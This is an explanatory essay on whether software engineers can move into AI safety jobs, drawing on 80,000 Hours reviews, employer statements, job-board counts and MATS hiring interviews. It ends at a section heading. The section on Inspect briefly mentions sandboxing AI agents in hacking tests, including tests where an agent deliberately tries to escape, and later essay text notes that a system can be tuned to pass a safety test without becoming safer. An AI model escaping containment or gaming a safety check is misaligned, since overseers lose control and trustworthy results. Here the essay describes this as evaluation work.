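# Software engineering as a career route into AI safety organizations

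## The 80,000 Hours case for software engineering

AI safety is the effort to reduce severe harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that act in ways their developers never intended. Safety teams inside AI companies, independent nonprofits and government institutes all do this work. Much of their research consists of experiments on AI models, and programmers may be able to enter the field by writing and maintaining the software for those experiments. They then have to decide whether to apply with their current skills or first retrain in machine learning, the methods by which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules that a person wrote.

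The best-known argument for applying is 80,000 Hours' *Software engineering*, a career review that Benjamin Hilton published on 4 February 2022. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches careers and advises people who want their work to do a lot of good. It counts AI among the world's most pressing problems.

A software engineer designs, builds and maintains software, with or without knowledge of machine learning. A research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments that AI research depends on. A research scientist chooses the questions, designs the studies and interprets the results, and often holds a PhD. However, many organizations make no clear distinction between engineers and researchers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Software and tech skills*. Career advice of this kind also uses the term "career capital" for the skills, connections, credentials and savings that put a person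 in a better position to do useful work later.

### From the 2018 guide to the 2022 review

Hilton was revising advice from 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide published that November to accompany its podcast interview with the engineers Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler. Most of the guide is a course of study in which the reader learns the basics, then spends at least 200 hours rebuilding well-known algorithms from published papers and debugging them.

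80,000 Hours used Ziegler as its detailed example. In January 2018, Ziegler had strong software skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning, and asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn. Ziegler then spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial, error and reward) full-time. Ziegler and a housemate worked through 20 to 30 papers and spent two to ten days on each algorithm. OpenAI's safety team then hired Ziegler as a machine learning engineer.

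But even in 2018, the course was only for some jobs. 80,000 Hours said that other engineering roles on safety teams required no machine learning, and that anyone who could pass a Google software interview might be ready to apply right away. It listed such openings at OpenAI and at two smaller research organizations, MIRI and Ought.

So the 2022 review moved the emphasis more than it changed the rule. Hilton wrote that it was now easier than 80,000 Hours had thought to get a safety-related engineering job without explicit machine learning experience. The review offers a rough test. Someone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature or fix a bug in a major machine learning library could probably apply directly to Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. (Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, had proposed a similar test in 2021.)

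The 200 hours suggested in 2018 amount to five working weeks, not much more than the "a few weeks" allowed by Hilton's 2022 test. In 2018 that time was for studying papers and algorithms, whereas in 2022 it was for ordinary engineering in someone else's machine learning code. Anyone who passes the test has therefore still read a fair amount of that code. This supports the claim that a good engineer needs no separate period of retraining, but not the stronger claim that machine learning knowledge is useless or optional. 80,000 Hours still calls machine learning engineering a core skill for technical safety research on its skills page.

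### The argument, step by step

Hilton argues that AI safety research has become more experimental and so needs software engineers to build the tools for its experiments. The success of deep learning models such as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, persuaded many experts that existing methods might be enough to produce AI that transforms society. Safety researchers increasingly worked on neural networks directly, looking for risks and testing ways to reduce them.

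The experiments are also expensive. Hilton wrote that a single experiment on a very large network can cost millions of dollars, so even a small gain in efficiency is worth paying an engineer for. The results need protecting too, since a finding that helps make AI safe can also help somebody build an unsafe system sooner. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told 80,000 Hours in a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that very large models are so unwieldy that much of the usual infrastructure stops working, and a team has to build specialized tools before it can do safety research on them.

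The case for outsiders also depends on the jobs being hard to fill. Hilton reported that many people at AI safety organizations and other nonprofits found it very hard to hire "extremely talented" software engineers, and that experts expected engineering talent to remain a key bottleneck for many years. A shortage of exceptional engineers does not necessarily mean that competent ones are in demand. Hilton also lists as a drawback of the career that probably only a small proportion of exceptional programmers will have a very large impact.

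In Hilton's account, people become that good mostly by doing a normal job. A new starter at a big technology company takes about two years to work independently, and about two more to manage projects and advise colleagues. The big firms probably train people better than outside courses do. Startups teach less but give engineers responsibility sooner. Both build career capital that keeps its value even if the engineer never moves into AI safety. Front-end engineers, who build the parts of a program that users see, gain experience that transfers less well. On a mature product they may spend years testing small tweaks, and research organizations mostly want back-end work, on the systems underneath.

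Finally, Hilton compares direct work with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. In early 2022, entry-level salaries for engineers in the United States started at around $110,000. Google started its engineers at about $180,000 including stock and bonuses, and a successful engineer's pay could pass $500,000 within a few years. Hilton still judged that working on a problem directly would usually do more good. The review doesn't support this judgement with a calculation, but the leading AI companies and many safety nonprofits offer competitive pay, so an engineer who switches to direct work may give up little income.

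The people Hilton consulted suggested that engineers who can choose their specialty pick distributed systems (making many computers work on one task), numerical systems (software for heavy mathematical computation) or security. Olah's hiring needs in 2021 fit the first of these closely. Anthropic had 17 staff, and its most urgent vacancies were two engineering jobs and a security job. One engineer would keep the company's computing cluster running. The other, a "systems researcher", would work out how to spread enormous models across it efficiently. For the second job, Olah wanted someone with strong engineering skills and experience with distributed systems or low-level hardware, and expected them to learn some machine learning after starting. Olah's description is the most direct support for Hilton's claim from an employer of that period, but it covers one unusual job at one very young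 company.

80,000 Hours rates the whole path "sometimes recommended", meaning that it will be the best option for some people who fit it especially well. The rating rests mostly on conversations. Hilton thanks thirteen people for discussions and comments, several of whom worked at Anthropic, including its co-founder Ben Mann. Such people know what their teams lack, but they also want applicants, and the career has worked out for them. The review doesn't count vacancies or report how many engineers tried the move and failed. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), also from 80,000 Hours, discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which is another reason for caution. These concerns don't make the review wrong, but the hiring premise, on which the rest depends, needs evidence from elsewhere.

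### What a 10% gain is worth

Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its cluster, and Olah found it "very, very easy to imagine" that a good systems researcher would raise efficiency by at least 10%. If the budget was $30 million, a 10% gain would yield an extra $3 million worth of computing every year, far more than almost any engineer could donate.

That figure assumes that none of the gain would have happened without the engineer. If the company would otherwise have hired somebody who managed 7%, the engineer adds only the remaining 3%, or $900,000. If the runner-up would have managed 9%, the engineer adds $300,000. If nobody suitable would have taken the job that year, the engineer adds the full $3 million. Anthropic was probably close to this last case in 2021, because its researchers were doing the infrastructure work themselves. Olah thought an infrastructure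 specialist would free well over an hour of researcher time for each hour worked.

Then there is the question of what the extra computing is for. Olah said that safety and capabilities work at Anthropic were too intertwined to separate cleanly, and floated 50% or 70% as a loose guess at the safety share. Take half. The $900,000 becomes $450,000 and the $300,000 becomes $150,000. An engineer who earns $500,000 and donates half of it gives $250,000. So direct work wins comfortably when the engineer is hard to replace, and loses when the next candidate is nearly as good. (All of these inputs except Olah's 10% are illustrative, and his was a guess by someone who was trying to fill the job.)

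Anthropic has also changed since 2021, when it did research and sold nothing. In a July 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann said that making inference (running finished models to answer requests) 1% or 5% more efficient was worth "an incredible amount of money" to the business. An engineer who finds that 1% today may create more dollar value than Olah's hire would have, but much less of that value clearly contributes to safety.

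### Engineering that speeds up AI

Hilton also warns that engineers might accidentally increase the danger from AI by speeding up the field's technical development. The review calls this a serious risk, but Hilton was unsure which projects to avoid and reported that experts expected most non-safety projects to do no harm.

80,000 Hours has since become warier. In its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, it now says that the overwhelming majority of roles speed up progress toward transformative AI. It advises readers to avoid those roles unless they have great trust in the company's leadership and structures. It makes exceptions for work aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research and engineering or information security. It suspects that scaling up models speeds up progress more than any other technical work.

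This fits poorly with Hilton's list of specialties, which includes distributed systems, the skill that makes bigger training runs possible. Security looks like the safest of the three, since 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems does good no matter how responsible the company is.

80,000 Hours finds it a weak defense for an engineer to say that somebody else would do the work anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the engineer would do the work better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that the companies are short of talent. The same reasoning supports the value of Olah's hire, so an engineer who takes credit for the efficiency gain must also take responsibility for the acceleration that comes with it.

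One better reply is that if computing power keeps growing while AI research slows, a later burst of progress could be faster and more dangerous, so some acceleration now may do less harm than it appears to. Olah's own defence was that the most effective safety research might require large models. If access to them makes each hour of safety work many times more productive (Olah tried out a ratio of 20 to 1), that could outweigh a company's contribution to the race. This defence depends on the size of that multiplier, which nobody had measured.

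By the autumn of 2026 the argument had extended to the safety teams themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter in the online publication Transformer titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He asked employees to consider whether they wanted to belong to an effort that may be pushing humanity "towards the brink". He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that their safety work is failing to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has a stake in the answer because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is building its own AI and recruiting people to join.

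Rohin Shah, who leads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, had taken nearly the opposite view in December 2025, in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Shah called company safety teams "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level". He reasoned that a model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages and following instructions, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. He thinks good ideas are plentiful and the hard part is getting one into the product without breaking something, which requires people inside the company. Shah has a stake too, since he leads such a team.

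Shah and Bengio are partly answering different questions, so a person could accept both claims. Shah is talking about what makes a given model safer, and Bengio about whether the companies should be building such models at this pace. Neither of them settles the disagreement that matters for a career, which is whether safer models reduce the total risk or mainly help the companies go faster.

Some recent evidence favours Bengio. Joe Benton, who was leaving Anthropic to join METR, an independent organization that assesses AI risks, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that former colleagues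 had become afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as before. OpenAI disputes their account. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the Associated Press (2026) quoted the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Employees of frontier AI companies can still speak collectively. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It is unclear whether the statement will change that pace.

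The disagreement between Bengio and Shah addresses only part of a software engineer's decision, because Shah was defending safety teams. An engineer on such a team might build tests that detect dangerous behaviour, or fit a monitoring system into a product. An engineer who keeps the main training cluster running at the same company might have the same title and similar skills, but would be helping to build more powerful models. Shah's defence does not cover that second job, and 80,000 Hours now advises most readers against work of that kind, although it closely resembles the job in Olah's example. The distinction hardly mattered in a research company of 17 people, because everyone used the same cluster, but it is the main consideration in a large company with products to ship.

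Engineers can avoid part of the problem by working at independent organizations. 80,000 Hours suggests METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Shah named Redwood's work on controlling untrustworthy models as the outside research most useful to Google DeepMind. Engineers who prefer an AI company need to check the job description, even after they apply, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for different ones.

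## Engineering and research jobs as employers describe them

Whether a software engineer can do useful safety work without retraining depends on the work. One of the best-documented examples is Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released in May 2024. METR and Apollo Research, two of the independent organizations that 80,000 Hours suggests to engineers, now build their own tests on it.

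J.J. Allaire, founder of the data science software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, as Husain (2025) recounts in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*.

### What Inspect's engineers built

A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset holds the tasks and the correct answers or guidance for grading. The solver is a function that determines how the model works on each task, which can mean a single reply or a long loop of running commands and reading the output. The scorer compares the result with the correct answer or grading guidance.

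A researcher testing one model on twenty questions could write all of this code in an afternoon. AISI runs thousands of evaluations, and at that scale networks fail and model hosts limit the rate of requests. Inspect retries what failed, keeps completed samples, and resumes interrupted runs. It also logs every prompt, reply and command, without which a researcher could not tell whether a low score meant the model was incapable of the task or the test had broken partway through.

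It was harder to contain AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line. An agent runs code it has written, and some of AISI's tests check how good it is at hacking. Software engineers have long run untrusted programs in sandboxes, environments cut off from the rest of a computer system, but those available for AI tests were too limited, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Some ran Python code safely but gave the agent no access to the internet or to files. An agent that fails a hacking task under those conditions might have succeeded with ordinary tools, so the result could make a dangerous model look safe.

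AISI's engineers kept Inspect outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and collects the output, so the agent's code never needs to run on the machine that controls the test. The engineers then wrote three plugins for different levels of risk, the strictest of which gives the agent a full virtual machine. AISI saw the main danger as an agent accidentally damaging infrastructure, although AISI also runs tests in which the agent deliberately tries to escape.

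Inspect needs a good deal of other software around it. In June 2026 AISI published an engineering playbook that covers the rest of the infrastructure, including the supercomputers that host the largest open models and the systems that track researchers' spending on calls to outside models. AISI described much of this work as invisible, rarely documented and "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation".

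Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of samples on its own evaluation framework, which was narrower than Inspect and in some ways better suited to its needs. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it switched, although it expected the move to take weeks and introduce new bugs. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Inspect was likely to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR made a similar move away from its own tool, Vivaria, and has since built a platform called Hawk on top of Inspect. Nearly all of Hawk's functions would be familiar to back-end engineers in other industries: it starts isolated containers in the cloud, manages passwords for model providers, loads results into a database and serves a website for browsing them.

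Deciding which tests are worth running takes more than this engineering. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), written by the maintainers of a public collection of tests for Inspect, reports that judging a test's quality and usefulness requires careful analysis and often expertise in the test's subject.

### A case that needs more machine learning

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a large model's internal activity into patterns, many of which match concepts a person would recognize. The mathematics is fairly simple, but scaling it up was a hard engineering problem, according to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*. An autoencoder for a commercial model doesn't fit on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI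 models), so engineers must split it across several.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to train one on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. It first had to process 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and record the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it reads. At 100 tokens per second, that would take about 347 days.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers modified SGLang, an existing program for running large models quickly. SGLang is fast partly because it merges text from unrelated requests into one batch and cuts long documents into chunks, which jumbles the activations. The engineers had to label each activation with its document and position so that researchers could trace a pattern back to the text that caused it. They also had to move about 33 terabytes of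 data off the GPUs without leaving the GPUs idle. The finished system could do the job in six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each.

Much of the roughly thousandfold speedup, from a year to six hours, comes from using more machines. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, so the engineering made the job perhaps 25 times faster, which still lets researchers test ideas much more often.

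Goodfire's engineers needed to know how processing a prompt differs from generating a reply, and where in each layer the eight GPUs combine their partial results. Few web developers know either. Building Hawk requires much less of this knowledge, so even among jobs that are mostly infrastructure, the amount of machine learning an engineer needs varies a lot.

### Jones's test

In 2018, Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's technical safety team, recommended getting a PhD in machine learning because the team most lacked people with that degree or equivalent experience (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*).

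Less than four years later, in 2021, Andy Jones of Anthropic gave nearly the opposite advice. Jones wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organizations felt the same. The experiments that GPT-3 had made possible ran on hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size.

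According to Jones, the division between research and engineering was disappearing, because even the first prototype now took serious engineering. Anthropic drew no hard line between researchers and engineers. Jones thought many engineers wrongly imagined researchers inventing interesting prototypes and handing them to engineers to clean up, so they applied for research positions instead, where interviewers judged them on things they were worse at.

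Jones backed this up with anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves (graphs of how a model improves during training) and testing changes to a model's architecture, while one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call each other. The new hire who had most excited the staff was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

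These stories are good evidence that people at one small company did each other's jobs, but weaker evidence about who decided what the company should study. The GPT-3 example is also about building a more capable model, which is not safety research.

Jones's test for applicants was almost the same as Hilton's later one, which was to write a new feature or bug fix for a major machine learning library. Jones liked it because it resembled the daily work of Anthropic's engineers. Someone who could get a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase, submitted for review) accepted by PyTorch, one such library, could probably do the same with Anthropic's internal code. Jones also asked applicants for their thoughts on AI and the future, and wanted a nuanced answer.

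One reader objected to the test because an engineer has to know a library and its shortcomings well before thinking of anything worth adding to it. Another complained that "great" was too vague, and Jones replied that several engineers had tried hard to define great engineering and failed. A third asked how there could be a shortage when so many people at effective altruism meetups were software engineers. Jones answered that many of them didn't know about the jobs or lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic wanted very, very good engineers.

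That last condition probably explains most of the puzzle, because there was no general shortage of programmers who wanted to work on AI safety. Redwood Research had just received 500 applications for a machine learning boot camp with 30 places, and it turned away many people it considered promising and competent.

A developer who knew almost no machine learning asked Jones how much they would need to learn. Jones estimated that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months of full-time work before a lack of machine learning knowledge stopped being the main obstacle to getting hired as a machine learning engineer. Someone without that mathematics would need longer, though Jones found it harder to predict how much longer.

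Three months of full-time study is about 500 hours, more than double the 200 hours of practice that 80,000 Hours had set as a minimum in 2018. Someone studying ten hours a week around a job would need about a year. So even by Jones's estimate, an engineer with no machine learning background has to retrain to become a machine learning engineer, though for far less time than a PhD takes. "No retraining" better describes jobs in security or general infrastructure, and Jones counted comfort with machine learning papers as a bonus for Anthropic's engineers, not a requirement.

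### What employers say now

According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff had no prior machine learning experience. Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have as much influence on the company's direction as anyone else. It also says that all of its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author.

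The "half" is less informative than it looks because it covers the whole company, including people who build products, and the safety teams could be very different. It also counts early employees along with recent hires, so it could stay high for years after the company became pickier. According to the page, about half of the technical staff have PhDs, but it doesn't explain how the two halves overlap. Perhaps most of the people who were new to machine learning had doctorates in physics or mathematics, in which case the figure gives an ordinary programmer little reason for optimism.

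Nor does it give an applicant's chances. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for ten jobs and 900 of them have no machine learning experience. If the company hires five people from each group, half of its new staff will have had no experience, but an inexperienced applicant's chance was about 0.6% and an experienced one's was 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

Anthropic's alignment science team, which does safety research, expects more of applicants in its job advertisements than the careers page suggests. The title *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* combines the two jobs. According to a copy of the London advertisement, applicants should have significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and some experience of contributing to empirical AI research. A good programmer from a bank would meet only the first requirement, though a serious side project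 might satisfy the second. Even the advertisement for a job building tools for Anthropic's researchers lists prior research experience among the signs of a good fit.

Google DeepMind's safety team has moved toward a single role. In early 2025 it advertised separately for research scientists and research engineers, and planned to focus on engineers in its first round of hiring. It invited strong software engineers with "some ML background" to apply for the engineering job and did not expect a PhD. Shah, the team's leader, guessed that a small percentage increase in staff would be worth about ten times as much as the same increase in computing power.

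Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that their team thought of everyone it was hiring as a "member of technical staff", a title that some AI companies give to both engineers and researchers. They still expected some people to be more like engineers and others more like scientists. They wrote that some roles depend more on engineering skill and don't necessarily require an experienced researcher, but that every researcher has to be a fairly skilled engineer. They mostly cared how productive a candidate would be with strong coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps.

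A researcher who can't program well would struggle at Google DeepMind, but an engineer may find a place there without ever having led a research project. Even when researchers and engineers share a title, their work can differ, and MATS, a training program for safety researchers, still identifies separate tracks for research and implementation.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, makes the most generous offer to newcomers. It requires either significant software engineering experience or experience applying machine learning, and explicitly encourages strong software engineers who are new to the field. It in effect pays them to retrain, since they learn through code review and pair programming and can take time to study. Its engineers are also credited as authors on papers. Its advertised salary of $100,000 to $190,000 is low by the standards of big technology companies.

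All of these employers are advertising, and an employer loses little by attracting too many applicants, so their warnings are more credible than their encouragement. For example, Farquhar and Shah tell researchers that they must be able to engineer. This discourages some people from applying, and Farquhar and Shah would have little reason to say it if it weren't true.

### Who chooses the questions

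In the December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah said the Google DeepMind team had come to put more emphasis on software engineering relative to machine learning research. Over the previous year or two, it had come to need people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. A change to Gemini can break so many other things that most of the effort goes into checking that it hasn't.

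Some of that work happens outside the model. When the company finds a safety problem in a product that people are already using, it mostly adjusts the filters around the model, which are much easier to change than the model itself. Shah still wanted people with research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and judge which experiments are worth running. An engineer who installs a safety measure has to test whether it works, and it is easy to tune a system to pass the test without making it safer.

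Shah was describing the mix of skills one team wanted, not the number of vacancies, and at the time Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. The argument also applies best to a company with a product to ship. A small nonprofit looking for new ways to make AI safe has no product like Gemini that its work could break, and it may care much more about finding a good idea.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argues for the research track in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024). He thinks the field badly needs "research leads", people who generate research ideas, pick the best ones and decide what to do when the results come in. Being a very good engineer helps them try more ideas, but they still have to learn from the results.

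Gleave thinks a PhD teaches this better than an engineering job because students get regular feedback from a supervisor. Testing an idea may take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often see within a meeting that it won't work and explain why. A student who proposes an idea every week can therefore get feedback on about 26 ideas in the time it would take to test one. Research engineers at companies get less of this practice, since managers often set the agenda. Gleave also observes that most research leads at the companies seem to have PhDs.

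That last observation is weak evidence, because many of today's leads entered the field when teams like Leike's were asking for PhDs. Leads don't always set the agenda, either. At Google DeepMind in early 2025, members of the safety team generally chose their own projects, as long as they could find collaborators and persuade Shah that the work might matter. (Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, but called the number completely made up.) An engineer there could practise choosing research questions, but would have to argue for them against people with years more research experience.

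The feedback argument is stronger, though it depends on finding a good supervisor. One commenter objected that many PhDs teach bad methods and reward obscure writing. Gleave accepted much of this but replied that even a mediocre program teaches habits such as comparing results with a baseline and repeating an experiment with different random seeds. He said these habits were often missing from the work of AI safety researchers without that training.

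Gleave and Shah disagree less than they seem to. Gleave recommends a research engineer job on a great team for anyone who mainly wants to carry out experiments well, and concedes that if current approaches to safety are more or less sufficient, the most valuable work may be implementing them. Shah believes something similar about his own team. Their main disagreement is over whether the field lacks good ideas or people to carry them out, and an engineer who agrees with Shah has little reason to spend years on a doctorate.

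Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years. In 2024, Gleave considered this path unattractive for anyone who expected AI to transform society within five years, but much better for someone who expected it in ten. A commenter pointed out that "within ten years" includes next year, so anyone unsure of the date should allow for the chance that the training will finish too late. Doing safety research during the PhD reduces that risk, but a student can't do this if the supervisor works on something else.

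Engineers who can't decide between engineering and research may not have to choose right away. Gleave suggests that a year or two as a research engineer can be a good start even for a future research lead, because people learn engineering faster in a company than at a university. Those who might later do a PhD would benefit from a job that lets them publish and earn a strong recommendation letter, since both matter for getting into a good program. They would also benefit from keeping their spending down, because a student's stipend is far less than an engineer's salary.

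## What job postings and hiring interviews show

The 80,000 Hours job board tags each opening with the one to three skills that matter most for it. Between March 2023 and March 2026, it listed 3,654 openings in AI safety and security from 540 organizations. Software engineering was tagged on 758 of them (20.7%), and research, the most common tag, on 43%.

### Engineering jobs on the 80,000 Hours board

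The share of engineering jobs varies a lot by employer, as does the share of those jobs that also call for research skills:

| Employer | Openings | Software engineering | Engineering openings that also ask for research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3,654 | 758 (20.7%) | 362 (48%) |
| AI companies | 645 | 253 (39.2%) | 111 (44%) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 71 (33.0%) | 45 (63%) |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 20 (11.7%) | 15 (75%) |

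Slightly more than half of the engineering openings, 396 of 758, had no research tag. That is encouraging for an engineer who doesn't want to become a researcher. However, the board has no tag for machine learning, so the count doesn't show how many of those 396 jobs require it. Some infrastructure jobs, such as Goodfire's, require a good deal of it.

Many of the engineering jobs without a research tag were probably in security. Across the whole board, 231 engineering openings were also tagged information security. The share was much larger at the AI companies, where 129 of 253 engineering openings had both tags. Between 13 and 65 of the 253 (5% to 26%) had neither a research nor a security tag. The low figure assumes that no opening had all three tags, though some probably did. The high figure assumes that all 52 of the companies' openings that combined research with security were also engineering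 jobs. A back-end engineer with no research or security experience was therefore a natural fit for about a quarter of the companies' engineering jobs at most.

This supports Hilton's advice to specialize in security. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, adds that very few programs train people for AI security, even though nearly half of the AI companies' openings on the board required it.

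Nonprofits offer fewer opportunities for engineers. Across 440 openings at 53 nonprofits, the most common skills sought were research, policy and outreach, in that order. The nonprofits looked for people who could write and organize events more often than they looked for programmers.

These counts miss jobs that organizations fill without advertising. One posting may lead to several hires, and an employer may post the same job twice. The AI company group includes Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as well as the companies with the best-known safety teams, and some of its security jobs involve protecting the company, not safety research. The biggest weakness is that the counts don't measure how many people want these jobs.

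### What employers find hard to hire

The training program MATS has twice asked employers who they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others. They divided researchers into "iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results; "connectors", who create new research agendas; and "amplifiers", who manage other researchers and make them more productive.

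Most organizations wanted iterators. This was fairly good news for engineers, because nearly all iterators had proved themselves in another field first, often as fast-working engineers. But iterators from outside AI safety could still need six months or more of further training, and safety teams at frontier AI companies most wanted experienced iterators with a strong machine learning background. Almost every job at those companies also required very strong software skills, and many developers "risk drowning" in codebases as large as theirs.

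A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the three types understated the need for research engineers. They said that one of the team's main papers, on scaling up sparse autoencoders, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. But they also said the team's most important vacancy was for a manager, since a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth.

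MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 interviews of hiring managers, research leads and funders. It reports overall impressions, without counting how many interviewees held each view. By then, the main theme had become a shortage of people to supervise others. Plenty of talented junior researchers were arriving, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few well, even when there is money to hire more. Employers had responded by becoming "hyper-selective", hiring people who could work almost unsupervised from the start.

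MATS distinguishes research jobs at frontier AI companies from implementation jobs, which consist of putting safety measures into products. Implementation jobs require senior software engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry. The companies fill these jobs largely from their existing engineering staff, who already know the internal systems, although the work would seem to suit experienced engineers with no research background. MATS thought outsiders had a better chance of getting a research job than an implementation job if they had specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or were strongly committed to the mission.

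An engineer could therefore join one of these companies in an ordinary role and try to transfer. But 80,000 Hours advises most readers to avoid those roles, and the transfer isn't guaranteed. The engineers best qualified to build safety measures into a product may first have to spend a year or two making it more powerful.

In early 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote of a shortage of software engineers "at the cutting edge of research into AI safety". Its later survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organizations gives a different impression. *Survey results*, published in 2025, reports that these leaders struggled to find great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI, but does not list software engineers.

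The two findings aren't strictly comparable. Hilton's sources for the 2022 review were mostly engineers, while the leaders in 2025 ran organizations of many kinds, and a leader might find engineers hard to hire but a chief of staff even harder. 80,000 Hours also didn't say how many of the 38 named each profile. Still, engineers would probably have made the list if they were now the field's key bottleneck, as the experts in 2022 expected them to be for many years.

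*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* summarizes conversations between BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, and more than ten hiring managers, mainly at organizations with fewer than 50 staff. The managers hope to find engineers who have shipped good code somewhere demanding, such as a big technology company or a fast-moving startup, and who can make sound decisions about the architecture of a complex system. These engineers can also help junior colleagues who are stuck and turn vague requirements into working software in an unfamiliar setting. They don't need years of experience in AI safety, but they need to explain convincingly why the work matters to them.

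This is close to what Hilton described in 2022. The employers still want engineers from outside the field and don't insist on a machine learning degree. But they mostly want people who have done the job well for several years, so a strong graduate in a first job at a technology company would struggle to fit the description.

### Applicants' experience

People who try to make the move often find it slow and confusing. In one set of interviews, 18 professionals described their efforts to enter AI safety. They came from technology, law, government and other fields, and had about 15 years' experience on average. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine said they didn't know which signals employers were looking for, and seven had reached a point where carrying on no longer felt sustainable. Because the group was small and mixed, the interviews are better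 evidence of how organizations hire than of the demand for programmers.

Employers in the same interviews also had problems. One had received 670 applications for a single post. Some candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, and others couldn't talk about the experience they had listed.

Some software engineers do move into AI safety work. Jen's *a plea to the laid off from an ex googler* describes an Amazon engineer who went through BlueDot's incubator and became a member of technical staff at Andon Labs, and a Google engineer who became a research fellow working alongside Redwood Research. Jen chose these cases to encourage people who had just lost their jobs, so they show only that the move is possible. A commenter who works at a safety organization replied that it had turned away people with exceptional talent and persistence in its latest hiring round.

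Fellowships are the usual way into research, and they have become very hard to get. Zurek reports that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although together they expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants (5.7%). MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks this down by the type of work applicants said they were interested in. Of the 277 who chose computing infrastructure, the most natural choice for many software engineers, six received an offer (2.2%), compared with 107 of the 1,683 who chose experimental research (6.4%). Applicants could choose several types, so some of those six may have been accepted for something else. An infrastructure engineer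 may well be better off applying for a job instead.

### A shortage with good people left over

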